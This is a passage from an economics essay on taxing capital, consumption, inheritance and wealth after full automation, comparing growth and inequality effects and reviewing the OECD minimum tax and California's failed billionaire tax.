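Trammell and Patel also accept that people without wealth would need help if wages disappeared. They suggest governments might even have to limit how quickly people spend their assets, so that people don't use up what they and their descendants would depend on.

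Mowshowitz expects a very small tax to be enough to pay for the help, and simple arithmetic supports this. If total income grew a thousandfold and the population stayed the same, 1 percent of that income would pay everyone ten times today's average income.

But a tax that small would barely reduce inequality. If everyone pays the same percentage of their income and the government divides the money equally, the Gini coefficient falls by that percentage. A 1 percent tax would lower it from 0.95 to about 0.94. Lowering it to 0.42, the current American figure before redistribution, would take a tax of about 56 percent. People who want only to prevent poverty can therefore support a much smaller tax than Trammell and Patel can.

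Even generous payments would leave recipients dependent on whoever was in power. Imas said on Patel's podcast that most people can now earn a living by working, but if they depended on a government check for basic needs, they would be at the mercy of elected officials. Mowshowitz says that once people have no leverage, any support they receive is charity, whether from the state or private donors. In Alexander's example, getting a moon would depend on Amodei keeping his pledge.

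Patel asked whether every kind of redistribution would have this problem. Imas thought giving people shares would help, because they would then have the same property rights as any other shareholder. He said the difficulty would be deciding which shares to give them.

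## Which tax would limit inequality, and at what cost

In a rich automated economy, a very small tax could keep everyone out of poverty but would leave inequality almost as high as before. Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality itself, so they repeat Piketty's main recommendation, a high tax on capital with rates that rise with wealth. They think high taxes would be easier to justify after full automation, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. But they admit that a capital tax would slow growth much more than it would today.

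### What a capital tax would cost in growth

Taxing capital lowers the return on saving, so people save less. Today that leaves the economy with fewer machines and less output, but growth eventually returns to its old rate, because long-run growth depends mainly on labor-saving technology. If capital alone drove growth, a permanent fall in saving would slow growth permanently.

An AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year after depreciation, and people discount future satisfaction by 3 percent a year, which measures their impatience. Suppose also that they have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their consumption always adds the same satisfaction, whether they start out rich or poor. They then let their consumption grow at a rate equal to the return they receive minus their impatience, and the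 whole economy grows at that rate:

growth rate = return on capital × (1 − tax rate) − impatience

Without a tax, the economy grows by 17 percent a year. A 30 percent tax on capital income lowers owners' after-tax return to 14 percent and growth to 11 percent. After fifty years, the untaxed economy would be about 14 times as large as the taxed one.

The tax also lets people consume more in the early years. If the government divides the revenue equally and people spend it instead of reinvesting it, total consumption rises immediately from 3 percent of the capital stock to 9 percent. Consumption then grows more slowly, and after about twenty years it is lower than it would have been without the tax. The more people care about their own later years and about later generations, the greater a sacrifice the tax will seem.

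### Why a flat consumption tax would not slow growth

Holden would tax consumption instead. According to Albrecht, the economist Basil Halperin similarly argued that even if labor income disappeared, a capital tax wouldn't be the only option, because governments could still tax consumption or something in fixed supply, such as land.

Suppose the government charges a 200 percent tax on consumption, so that $100 of goods costs $300. Someone with $300 can buy $100 of goods today, or invest the money at a 20 percent return and buy $120 of goods next year. Without the tax, the same $300 would buy $300 of goods today or $360 next year. Waiting gets people 20 percent more goods in either case, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. With a 30 percent tax on capital income, waiting would get them only 14 percent more.

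The table compares the two taxes in the AK economy above, where the Gini coefficient for wealth starts at 0.95. Each tax initially raises 6 percent of the capital stock's value a year, and the government divides the money equally.

| | No tax | 30% tax on capital income | 200% tax on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Total consumption in the first year, as a share of all capital | 3% | 9% | 3% |
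| First-year consumption of a person without wealth, as a share of average wealth | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Gini coefficient for consumption | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gini coefficient for wealth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two taxes limit inequality in consumption equally. At first, a person without wealth can consume three times as much under the capital tax as under the consumption tax, but after about twenty years that person would be better off under the consumption tax.

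The consumption tax works like a one-time levy on existing wealth, so it doesn't slow growth. At a rate of 200 percent, it cuts what every existing fortune can buy by two thirds, whenever the owner spends it. But the tax works this way only if people expect the rate to stay the same. If someone with $300 thought the rate would soon drop to 50 percent, she could wait and buy $200 of goods instead of $100. Trammell and Patel mention this risk as one reason to tax capital directly.

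### Why a flat tax would not spread ownership

Neither tax in the table makes wealth more equal. People spend their government payments, and everyone's capital grows at the same rate, so a person who starts with no capital never acquires any.

Trammell conceded Holden's point about efficiency in a passage he added to the essay on 3 January 2026. In an AK economy, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone causes no inefficiency. But if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, it's efficient for a few people to own everything. A flat tax would then slow the concentration of wealth, but a few people would still end up with all of it.

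Trammell and Patel conclude that if efficiency were all that mattered, one owner should hold all capital. People who object to concentrated wealth for political reasons need a tax code in which richer people can expect to pay a larger share of their wealth over time.

To limit inequality, the tax rate has to rise with wealth. In the earlier example of two families, the first family's wealth grows by 18 percent a year without taxes and the second's by 9. If both paid a flat 50 percent tax on their capital income and kept saving the same fractions of what was left, their wealth would grow by 9 and 4.5 percent, and the gap would keep widening. If only the first family paid the tax, both fortunes would grow by 9 percent. But such a tax falls on the people who add most to the capital stock, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that it would slow growth even if the government also subsidized saving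 by the poor.

Trammell and Patel also consider a progressive consumption tax. They think it would have roughly the same effects as a progressive tax on capital income, because people eventually consume every dollar they invest. They are right that it would slow growth, because someone who lets a fortune grow before spending it moves into a higher tax bracket, and so has a reason to spend sooner.

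But some owners might never spend their fortunes. Trammell expects people who want wealth for its own sake to end up with most of it. An owner with $1 trillion who bought $10 million of goods a year would pay $20 million a year under the 200 percent tax, or 0.002 percent of her wealth. This is a better reason to tax capital directly than the risk of changing rates, because the problem would exist even if the government never changed its rates.

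### Whether workers would pay a capital tax

Albrecht's objection concerns the decades before labor's share approaches zero. He assumes that savers insist on a fixed return after tax. If they require 5 percent and the government takes 30 percent of their capital income, machines must earn 7.1 percent before tax. Savers invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Owners then receive 5 percent on each dollar of capital, as they did before the tax, but workers have less equipment and earn lower wages.

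Owners could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital to another country, but Albrecht points out that they could still avoid it by spending their money instead of saving it.

He adds that the tax would hurt workers more if machines could replace them easily, because firms would then give up more of their machines. As a test of this claim, the table shows the long-run effect of a 30 percent tax on capital income after depreciation. In the economy modeled, capital initially receives a third of all income and earns 10 percent before depreciation and 5 percent after.

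| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | −14% | −25% | −43% |
| Output | −5% | −9% | −16% |
| Wages | −9.9% | −9.3% | −8.1% |
| Revenue, as a share of previous wages | 9.2% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Workers' total income if they receive all the revenue | −0.7% | −1.2% | −2.0% |

When capital can replace labor more easily, the tax shrinks capital and output more but lowers wages slightly less. As capital becomes more expensive, wages have to fall until firms can cover their costs again, and the size of that fall depends mostly on how much capital each worker uses at the start. Workers still lose more overall when substitution is easier, because the government has less capital to tax and so less money to give them. Automation would make the problem worse by raising capital's share of income. If capital started with half of all income, the same tax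 would lower wages by about 18 percent when the elasticity of substitution is one.

So Albrecht is right that a capital tax can leave workers poorer even if they receive every dollar it raises, but the tax would still reduce inequality. With an elasticity of one, owners' after-tax income falls by a quarter, because they own a quarter less capital, while workers lose about 1 percent. Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht says redistribution doesn't help when it would obviously reduce inequality. He suspects Albrecht is really concerned with how much workers earn or consume.

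Many workers would gain if the government paid everyone the same amount. In the same example, if everyone works, anyone who earns less than about 87 percent of the average wage would receive more from the government than they would lose in pay. Since a few very high earners pull up the average, that could be most people.

Mayr (2025), in *Taxing Capital in the Presence of Trickle-Down Effects*, gets a similar result with American data. He finds that a small increase in the capital tax would benefit roughly the poorest two thirds of the population if the government divided the revenue equally, even though wages would fall. If taxes on labor stayed the same, the best capital tax rate for a middle-income household would be 61 percent, compared with 41.5 percent now. Because capital adjusts slowly, people would receive larger payments for years before the full loss of capital. Mayr's estimates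 include those years, whereas Albrecht looks only at where the economy ends up.

Mayr's results support part of Albrecht's warning about easy substitution. Mayr estimates that, with a realistic elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a higher tax would cause an efficiency loss of 34 cents for each dollar it would raise if nobody changed their behavior. The loss would be 88 cents if capital and labor were perfect substitutes.

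A tax's effect on inequality also depends on how governments spend the revenue. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a capital tax that pays for a universal basic income reduces inequality in the short run. The reduction is smaller if the revenue goes to labor subsidies, and inequality rises if the revenue goes to subsidies for AI.

Albrecht's argument no longer holds once labor income is negligible. In the AK economy, capital earns 20 percent before tax however much of it there is, so owners can't recover the tax by making capital scarcer. They receive 14 percent after tax and keep investing because that is well above the 3 percent they require. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, each worker adds the same amount to output however many machines there are, so the tax doesn't lower wages and, as Mayr notes, owners bear all of it.

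Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel need savers to respond strongly to returns for capital to keep growing, but that if savers do, owners escape the tax. This is a real problem in his Scenario B, a long transition in which labor still matters. In his Scenario C, where labor's share approaches zero, savers can respond strongly to the tax by accumulating capital more slowly and still pay it.

### How the best tax changes as labor income disappears

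In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes a government should rely on as automation advances. They distinguish between an economy where people do little paid work but still consume most of the output, and one where AI systems also use most of the resources.

| | Labor income taxes | Consumption taxes | Capital income taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current economy | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
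| Labor is negligible | Irrelevant | Main source | Supporting |
| AI uses most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main source |

Taxes on labor stop being useful because there is too little labor income left to tax. Their formula for the most a government could raise this way is:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labor's share ÷ (1 + ε × labor's share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5, a labor tax can raise at most half of all output when labor receives two thirds of income, and at most 9.5 percent when labor receives a tenth.

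Consumption taxes then become the main source of revenue, for the reason Holden gave. Korinek and Lockwood show that if people can borrow and save freely and face no other complications, a government can replace any tax on the ordinary return to capital with a higher consumption tax without making anyone worse off. If there were no labor income, the government could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it wanted by raising the consumption tax high enough and making equal payments to everyone.

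In practice, people would evade a very high consumption tax or do more for themselves, such as cooking at home to avoid a 200 percent tax on restaurant meals. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see a supporting role for capital taxes where governments can't raise consumption taxes any further. A small capital tax changes saving very little but immediately moves money from rich to poor, so the best rate is above zero.

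Governments could pay for what they do now without extreme tax rates. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent would replace all current American taxes.

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to proposals for taxing AI. A tax on AI services that consumers buy, such as a chatbot subscription, is a consumption tax. A tax on computing hardware or factory robots discourages investment, so they would mostly save it for an economy where AI uses most of the resources.

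That economy could also arise without AI systems that have goals of their own, if a few human owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their income, like the trillionaire above. A consumption tax would raise little from such AI systems or owners, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital itself. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. With logarithmic utility, the best tax takes a share of the capital each year equal to people's rate of impatience, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent. If people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, the best rate can be higher, about 11 percent in an example where capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

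Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about the cost of taxing capital. He thinks losing some investment would be a minor problem if people still control AI and live in abundance. He also argues that people may be more willing to accept an economic system if its biggest winners pay tax, and that this acceptance could be worth more than the lost growth. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, even though the standard theory recommends against it.

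Korinek and Lockwood's results depend on judging taxes only by how much people consume and, while people still work, how much they have to work. They give no weight to who owns the capital or how much power ownership brings. Trammell and Patel can accept their whole analysis and still prefer a progressive capital tax, because they also want to spread power.

### Inheritance taxes

Trammell and Patel particularly favor taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones, perhaps on top of a grant for every newborn child. They argue that people care less about money they leave to their heirs than money they expect to spend themselves. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the wealth or consumption of the living.

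But an inheritance tax applies only about once a generation. To stop the gap between the two families from growing, it would have to take about 91 percent of each inheritance, every thirty years, from the family whose wealth grows faster. If the owners lived for 300 years, the gap would grow more than 20-billion-fold before any inheritance tax was due.

Mowshowitz expects there would be no inheritances to tax, because he thinks technology would have cured aging. He accepts that taxing people at death has some advantages over taxing them every year, but says it would badly distort their behavior if it had to raise a lot of money. For example, parents could avoid the tax by giving their wealth away before they die, unless the government taxed gifts too. Inheritance taxes would work best if automation arrived well before people began living much longer.

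### Land, luxuries and health care

A tax on land or minerals avoids the main drawback of a capital tax, because landlords can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. Trammell and Patel would therefore tax natural resources more heavily than other capital, but they don't think such taxes could limit inequality on their own.

It is hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system, which an owner might not build if the government taxed it. The larger problem is that a resource tax can't raise more than the resource earns. If an acre rents for $100 a year, nobody will want to own it when the yearly tax is $110. Natural resources other than urban land earn about 5 percent of world income. If the government took all of that and divided it equally, an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.90, assuming the same people own resources and other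 capital.

Including urban land would raise the limit, unless being near other people lost its value. On Patel's podcast, Imas agreed that a land tax would then raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. They would tax monopoly profits as well, which AI companies might earn on a large scale. But they warn that taxing something whose supply only looks fixed could reduce that supply. High taxes on rare earth deposits, for example, could discourage companies from searching for more.

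Mowshowitz thinks governments should tax natural resources anyway. He says such a tax would help pay for government but wouldn't solve the inequality problem. He adds that it would hardly differ from a wealth tax for someone who owned a whole galaxy.

Cowen's proposals in Marginal Revolution are closer to existing taxes. He would tax good homes in good locations, and perhaps luxuries such as paintings and yachts. He also expects people to live longer and spend far more on health care, and he calls taxing that spending the natural way to fix government budgets. He suggests that if the tax caused people to die at 95 instead of 97, their shorter lives might even have some social benefits.

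The housing tax has the strongest case, because much of the value of a good location comes from land in fixed supply. Luxury taxes would reach rich people who spend a lot on themselves, but not those who reinvest nearly everything. A tax on health care would do less to reduce inequality, since poor people also need care, and the tax would take a larger share of their budgets than of rich people's unless the government compensated them.

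Cowen also doubts that capital will soon replace labor nearly perfectly. He points out that if AI makes services much cheaper, wages will buy more, so workers could gain even without redistribution, although people without wages would not. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen treats the automated future too much like the present. He also objects that Cowen's taxes would fall on people and not on AIs, so if AIs could own wealth, people would lose influence faster.

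### Spending requirements

Trammell and Patel also suggest making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as foundations already must by law. If the government confiscated any shortfall, the rule would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. The two call this "somewhat ham-fisted", but think it might be easier to introduce because nobody would have to call it a tax.

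The requirement would have to be high to be effective. The faster-growing family in the earlier example earns 20 percent a year on its wealth and spends only 2 percent. To hold its growth to the other family's 9 percent, the government would have to make it spend 11 percent of its wealth every year. Someone with a trillion dollars would have to spend $110 billion a year.

Mowshowitz expects this to make people waste enormous resources just to comply. He also doubts that governments could define spending. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that some people would spend on things close to investment, such as research. If gifts counted as spending, an owner could comply without wasting anything, but could also give the money to friends, political allies or a foundation with the same aims. A progressive capital tax would slow the growth of large fortunes in much the same way, but the government would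 decide who received the money.

### Better returns for small savers

Governments could also try to reduce inequality by helping small savers earn what large investors earn. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, although taxpayers would bear more of the risk because they would insure those deposits. Governments could make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, or tax private companies more heavily. Trammell and Patel also mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities.

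If such measures raised the slower-growing family's return from 15 to 20 percent, its wealth would grow by 12 percent a year instead of 9. Because this family saves less, it would still fall behind the family whose wealth grew by 18 percent. These policies could narrow the gap in growth rates without discouraging saving, but they wouldn't close it, and they wouldn't help people who have no savings to invest.

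### State ownership and shares for everyone

The most direct way to equalize income from capital would be for the state to own all capital and pay everyone the same amount. Trammell and Patel say this wouldn't require central planning. AI entrepreneurs could compete, try new products and respond to prices, while the state owned the businesses and people decided how to spend their payments.

But the state would still have great power, and Mowshowitz criticizes high wealth taxes on similar grounds. He says robots might work just as hard whatever the tax rate, but someone would still have to decide what they worked on, and different people would choose differently.

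A government could instead own part of the capital or help citizens own it. Korinek and Lockwood favor sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares in AI companies. They see both as a kind of insurance. The shares should pay much more if AI replaces most workers, when wages and the tax revenue from them would shrink, and they would still earn modest returns if AI is less important than expected.

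On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that a government can decide how to raise money separately from how to distribute it. It could use a broad tax, such as a consumption tax, to buy shares in companies like Anthropic and give them to everyone. That would avoid singling out a few famous companies for confiscation. He thought the result would be similar to taking shares from their owners and handing them out directly.

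This seems to spread ownership with much less damage to growth, but only if people keep the shares. In the AK economy above, people with no other wealth would sell each year's shares and spend the money, as they would a cash payment. People who already owned capital would buy the shares, so wealth would stay as unequal as before. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict sales, perhaps by letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares. People would then have a lasting income and perhaps votes in the companies they owned, but less freedom to use their wealth than the rich have.

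## Whether governments could collect it, and what they have tried

A high tax on capital can limit inequality only if owners can't escape it by moving their capital or themselves. People care much more about which country they live in than about which country their factories are in. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital at lower rates than wages. They expect full automation to make capital even easier to move.

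### How quickly capital could leave

Owners rarely move a factory abroad, but they can build the next one in another country. In a version of Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has $100 million of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, so she invests her returns from both countries in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent a year, this takes about seven months.

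She can leave faster if she also stops replacing worn-out equipment in the high-tax country. The table shows how long it takes until she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country.

| Return after depreciation | She maintains her old equipment | It loses 10% of its value a year | It loses 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 9 months |
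| 100% | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Even with today's returns, owners of ordinary machinery could move most of it within a few years if nothing else mattered. Much of it stays in place because machines need workers, often with particular skills, and those workers seldom move with them. Probably the most important change after full automation is that robot factories could operate where few people live or where few have much education, at least until energy or minerals ran short.

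Trammell and Patel add that some capital might operate in international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction. This is only partly true under current law, because the country that registers a ship or spacecraft has jurisdiction over it. But owners could register in a country with low taxes.

A government could also tax its residents on everything they own, anywhere in the world. Moving a factory abroad would then not lower its owner's taxes. To avoid the tax, she would have to move herself, which people are much more reluctant to do, so the problem is more manageable than in the two-country example. But the government would have to know what its residents owned abroad, and the richest residents would still have a strong reason to leave.

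### Tax havens that outgrow everyone else

The United States has shown that a large country can get this information. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments they received from the United States if they didn't report their American customers. Swiss banks needed those payments much more than the United States needed any Swiss bank, and Trammell and Patel credit the law with ending Switzerland's banking secrecy.

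They fear that automation could reverse this balance. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, so other countries can punish them without losing much. A haven that didn't need workers could grow as fast as capital arrived. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and receives all new investment. If the world's capital grows by 3 percent a year, the haven will hold half of it after about 23 years. If it grows by 17 percent a year, as in the untaxed AK economy of the last section, that will take a little over four years. The haven might then be able to ignore sanctions, or threaten the countries that imposed them.

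Real investors would probably be more cautious. An island like Guernsey would soon run out of room, and a small state with half the world's factories might confiscate them or attract an invasion. Mowshowitz thinks a planetary wealth tax would be "quite doable" if the main powers wanted one, because they could restrict the movement of capital and force weaker jurisdictions to cooperate. That is plausible while havens are still weak, but at 17 percent growth the main powers would have only a few years to act.

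Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI would make cooperation easier. Better monitoring could quickly expose a country that broke an agreement. AI could also make threats more believable. A haven might expect countries to back down from sanctions that would also hurt them, but not if an AI system that nobody could overrule controlled the sanctions. But the haven could use the same technology to commit itself to resisting, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

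### The global minimum corporate tax

The closest thing to an international capital tax is the minimum tax on corporate profits that countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It sets a 15 percent rate for companies with revenues above €750 million. Suppose such a company earns €100 million in Bermuda and pays no tax there. Bermuda can collect the €15 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the company operates can.

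A haven that charges less than 15 percent therefore loses revenue without saving the company any money. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the tax, according to a Financial Times report that Speck (2026) discusses in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times (2026). Governments have thus found a way to tax mobile profits without relying on the goodwill of tax havens.

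But the arrangement has a large exception. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) reports that 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to a "side by side" system. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), this system exempts American multinationals from both backup rules starting in 2026, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. These companies still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The United States was powerful enough to end Swiss secrecy and to get this exemption, and a haven whose economy had outgrown its neighbors' could also get an exemption for its companies.

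The package also treats some tax incentives more leniently if companies have real operations in the country offering them. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through incentives instead of low rates. That could draw factories abroad, which is Trammell and Patel's main worry, as well as reported profits. Even a perfectly enforced 15 percent tax would be flat, so it wouldn't stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing the rest.

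Governments are also negotiating a United Nations convention on tax cooperation. Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026) says they should agree on a final text in mid-2027. Reddy (2026), in *New study shows proposed UN tax convention could see countries recover nearly $400 billion*, reports that the advocacy group estimates the convention could help countries recover nearly $400 billion in lost taxes. The group also finds that the European Union and Britain, which would gain the most, are among the strongest opponents.

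A global wealth tax is still only a proposal. In 2024 the economist Gabriel Zucman recommended to the G20 group of large economies that billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. G20 leaders promised to cooperate on taxing the very rich but didn't adopt his plan. Even with a 2 percent tax, the wealth of the faster-growing family in the earlier examples would still have grown by about 16 percent a year, instead of 18.

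### California's billionaire tax

When Trammell and Patel published their essay, Californians were already arguing about a wealth tax. A health care workers' union had proposed one to replace money that Congress had cut from Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. The plan reached the November 2026 ballot as Proposition 40.

The California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Proposition 40*, describes a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The tax would exclude most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Billionaires could pay in 2027 or, at extra cost, over five years, and 90 percent of the money would go to health care. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* adds that the tax would apply to all of a billionaire's taxable wealth, at a rate rising from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent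 at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.1 billion in taxable wealth would owe $55 million, and so would keep only $45 million of the last $100 million.

The measure failed 52.8 to 47.2 percent, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026). The union has talked of trying again in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to reverse the ban, because legislators can't override it.

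Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that the tax would have raised about $104 billion, though Saez gave the campaign unpaid advice on the tax's design. If the estimate is right, billionaires' spending against the tax was less than half a percent of what it would have cost them. The tax's defeat supports the fear that wealth can buy political power, but the money may not have been decisive. The state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, and so did Governor Gavin Newsom, even after the union behind the measure offered to cut the rate to 2 percent.

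Voters did support other taxes on the rich. ABC News notes that Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 in the same election. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with high incomes.

Proposition 40 would have done little about inequality in any case. Boll and colleagues find that the wealth of California's billionaires grew by 31 percent in 2025. At that pace, they would have recovered the cost of a 5 percent tax in a little over two months. A tax would have to be much larger and recur every year to limit inequality.

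### Whether billionaires would leave

Mowshowitz thinks a state could tax billionaires' income more heavily, but he called imposing a wealth tax now "grade-A stupid". He says most rich people put up with high taxes on income and realized gains if a place offers them enough, but people who face a wealth tax leave and take their capital with them. He admits technology investors are usually bluffing when they threaten to leave California, but he thought they meant it this time.

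Mowshowitz was particularly worried about startups. A founder whose $2 billion fortune was all in shares of a private company would owe $100 million and might have no easy way to raise it. He thought the tax would be unworkable even if founders could pay in shares. In January 2026 a prediction market gave the tax a 19 percent chance of raising more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz thought the chance was probably lower, but that even a 10 percent chance would discourage people from building companies there.

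Investment figures show no such effect so far. Boll and colleagues report that California companies received an average of 48 percent of American startup investment from 2006 to 2024, 60 percent in 2025 and 82 percent in the first half of 2026. But a few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the recent rise, which could hide a loss of other startups. The tax also never took effect, so nobody knows how founders would have responded to it.

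In *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, Munis (2026) counts six of California's 214 billionaires whom news outlets widely reported to have left in time to avoid the tax. They would have owed $27 billion. The economist Joshua Rauh and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the wealth the state hoped to tax had already gone, according to Cal State Fullerton. When a few people own so much, a government can lose a large part of its revenue if a handful of them leave.

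It isn't clear that all six would have escaped the tax. The union filed the final text in late November 2025, which left billionaires about five weeks to move, and California requires people to cut most of their ties with the state before it stops treating them as residents. Boll and colleagues think Larry Page may have managed this, but his Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who still worked mainly in California, probably hadn't. If Page and three others succeeded, the tax would have raised $89 billion instead of $104 billion. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to the backdated residency rule, with an uncertain outcome.

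People who leave also stop paying income tax. Boll and colleagues estimate this loss at about $0.5 billion a year if seven prominent billionaires left. Rauh and colleagues concluded that California would lose more income tax than it gained from the wealth tax, partly because they assumed these losses would be permanent. At their discount rate of 1.5 percent, losing $1 every year forever is equivalent to losing $67 today. Boll and colleagues reply that a one-time tax gives people no reason to stay away forever.

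People who left may have expected more wealth taxes to follow, which weakens that reply. On his podcast, Patel pointed out that the American income tax also began at a low rate and eventually reached about 40 percent for the highest earners. But even a permanent loss of $0.5 billion a year would have a present value of only about $34 billion, well below $89 billion. The net loss that Rauh and colleagues find also depends on a much higher estimate of how much income tax the richest people pay. According to Boll and colleagues, Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth in some recent years because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay.

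### What happened after earlier wealth taxes

Boll and colleagues also review what happened elsewhere. When every Spanish region except Madrid taxed wealth, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5 percent relative to the other regions. In Switzerland, an extra percentage point of wealth tax in one canton reduced taxable wealth there by 43 percent, and about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving. In the United States, state estate taxes reduced the number of billionaires who died in a state by 35 percent.

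From the Spanish and Swiss results, they estimate that each percentage point of a yearly wealth tax drives away about 10 percent of the wealth it applies to. If e is this percentage, then:

tax rate that raises the most revenue = 1 ÷ e

If e is 10, a rate of 10 percent a year raises the most revenue. That is probably too high as a general guide, because an e of 10 counts only people who move. If e is 43, the total Swiss response, the best rate is about 2.3 percent. The Swiss total also includes people reporting less wealth, which Boll and colleagues think California's rules would have made difficult.

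A tax rate that raises a lot of revenue may do little to limit inequality. In the example of two families, the government would have to take about 9 percent of the faster-growing family's wealth every year to keep it from pulling away. If each percentage point of tax drives away 10 percent of the remaining wealth, a 9 percent tax drives away about three fifths of it. The government could then collect close to the maximum possible revenue while most of the largest fortunes kept growing elsewhere.

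This is the best argument for Trammell and Patel's view that the tax has to be global. The Spanish and Swiss studies followed millionaires who could avoid a tax by moving within the country. Fewer people would emigrate to avoid a national tax, and nobody could avoid a worldwide one by moving.

### Spreading ownership without a wealth tax

Governments can also help people with little capital acquire some, and a few have started. One way is to let ordinary savers pool their money in investments now open only to large investors. In August 2025 President Trump told American regulators to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to hold stakes in private companies. This could give workers some of the returns that rich investors earn, but private funds often charge high fees, and savers can't easily check what their stakes are worth. Making it easier for companies to list publicly avoids some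 of these problems. Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since it listed in November 2026.

Public funds have a longer record. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil money. Norway's much larger fund, which also began with oil money, helps pay for public services instead. In 2024 the Norwegian government refused to let it invest in private equity, so it could still miss the early growth of successful companies.

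The federal act whose Medicaid cuts led to Proposition 40 also created the nearest American equivalent of universal basic capital. Every American child born from 2025 through 2028 gets $1,000 in an account invested in American shares, and generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18. By then it would grow to about $2,400 if shares return 5 percent a year, or about $26,600 if they return 20 percent. A billion-dollar fortune with the same returns would still be a million times as large.

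Which shares people receive would matter more if the grants were larger. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic's shares became worthless and some unknown robotics company took over the economy. Imas agreed that this was the main risk of universal basic capital. People who depended on the wrong shares could lose their income just as wages disappeared.

Owning shares in every listed company helps a public fund, but not if the most successful company does most of its growing while it is still private. Suppose listed companies are worth $10 trillion in total and the fund owns 10 percent of each. A private robotics company then takes most of their business. By the time it lists, it is worth $20 trillion and the others have fallen to $2 trillion. The fund's shares are now worth $0.2 trillion, so its share of the total value of listed companies has dropped from 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

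Imas also warned that universal basic capital would take time to produce an income, so it wouldn't help someone who lost their job six months after the program began. A negative income tax, which pays people below a certain income and taxes those above it, could protect that person from the day it became law, but a later government could abolish it just as quickly. Imas expects countries to need several policies at once.

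A government would not have to guess which companies will succeed if it took a small stake in every new one. But that would be a tax on capital, and Patel worried that people would invest less if they expected the government to keep taking larger stakes. Founders could also set up their companies in a country that did not take a stake.

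## Whether humans would still own and govern the wealth

The taxes and share schemes in the last two sections work only if humans own the wealth and human governments can redistribute it. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz argues that both conditions would probably fail in a world where machines could replace all human labor. He thinks whether people would keep any of the wealth matters much more than how they would divide it.

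### The premises Mowshowitz adds

Trammell and Patel state some of their assumptions openly, such as that governments redistribute little. Mowshowitz lists four others that he says the essay needs but leaves unstated:

- Humanity survives and can thrive.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly, even though machines think much better than they do.
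- Private property stays secure forever, however much one person owns.

The essay's tax proposals also require a human government that can make people pay. Mowshowitz found it unclear whether this government was supposed to be democratic.

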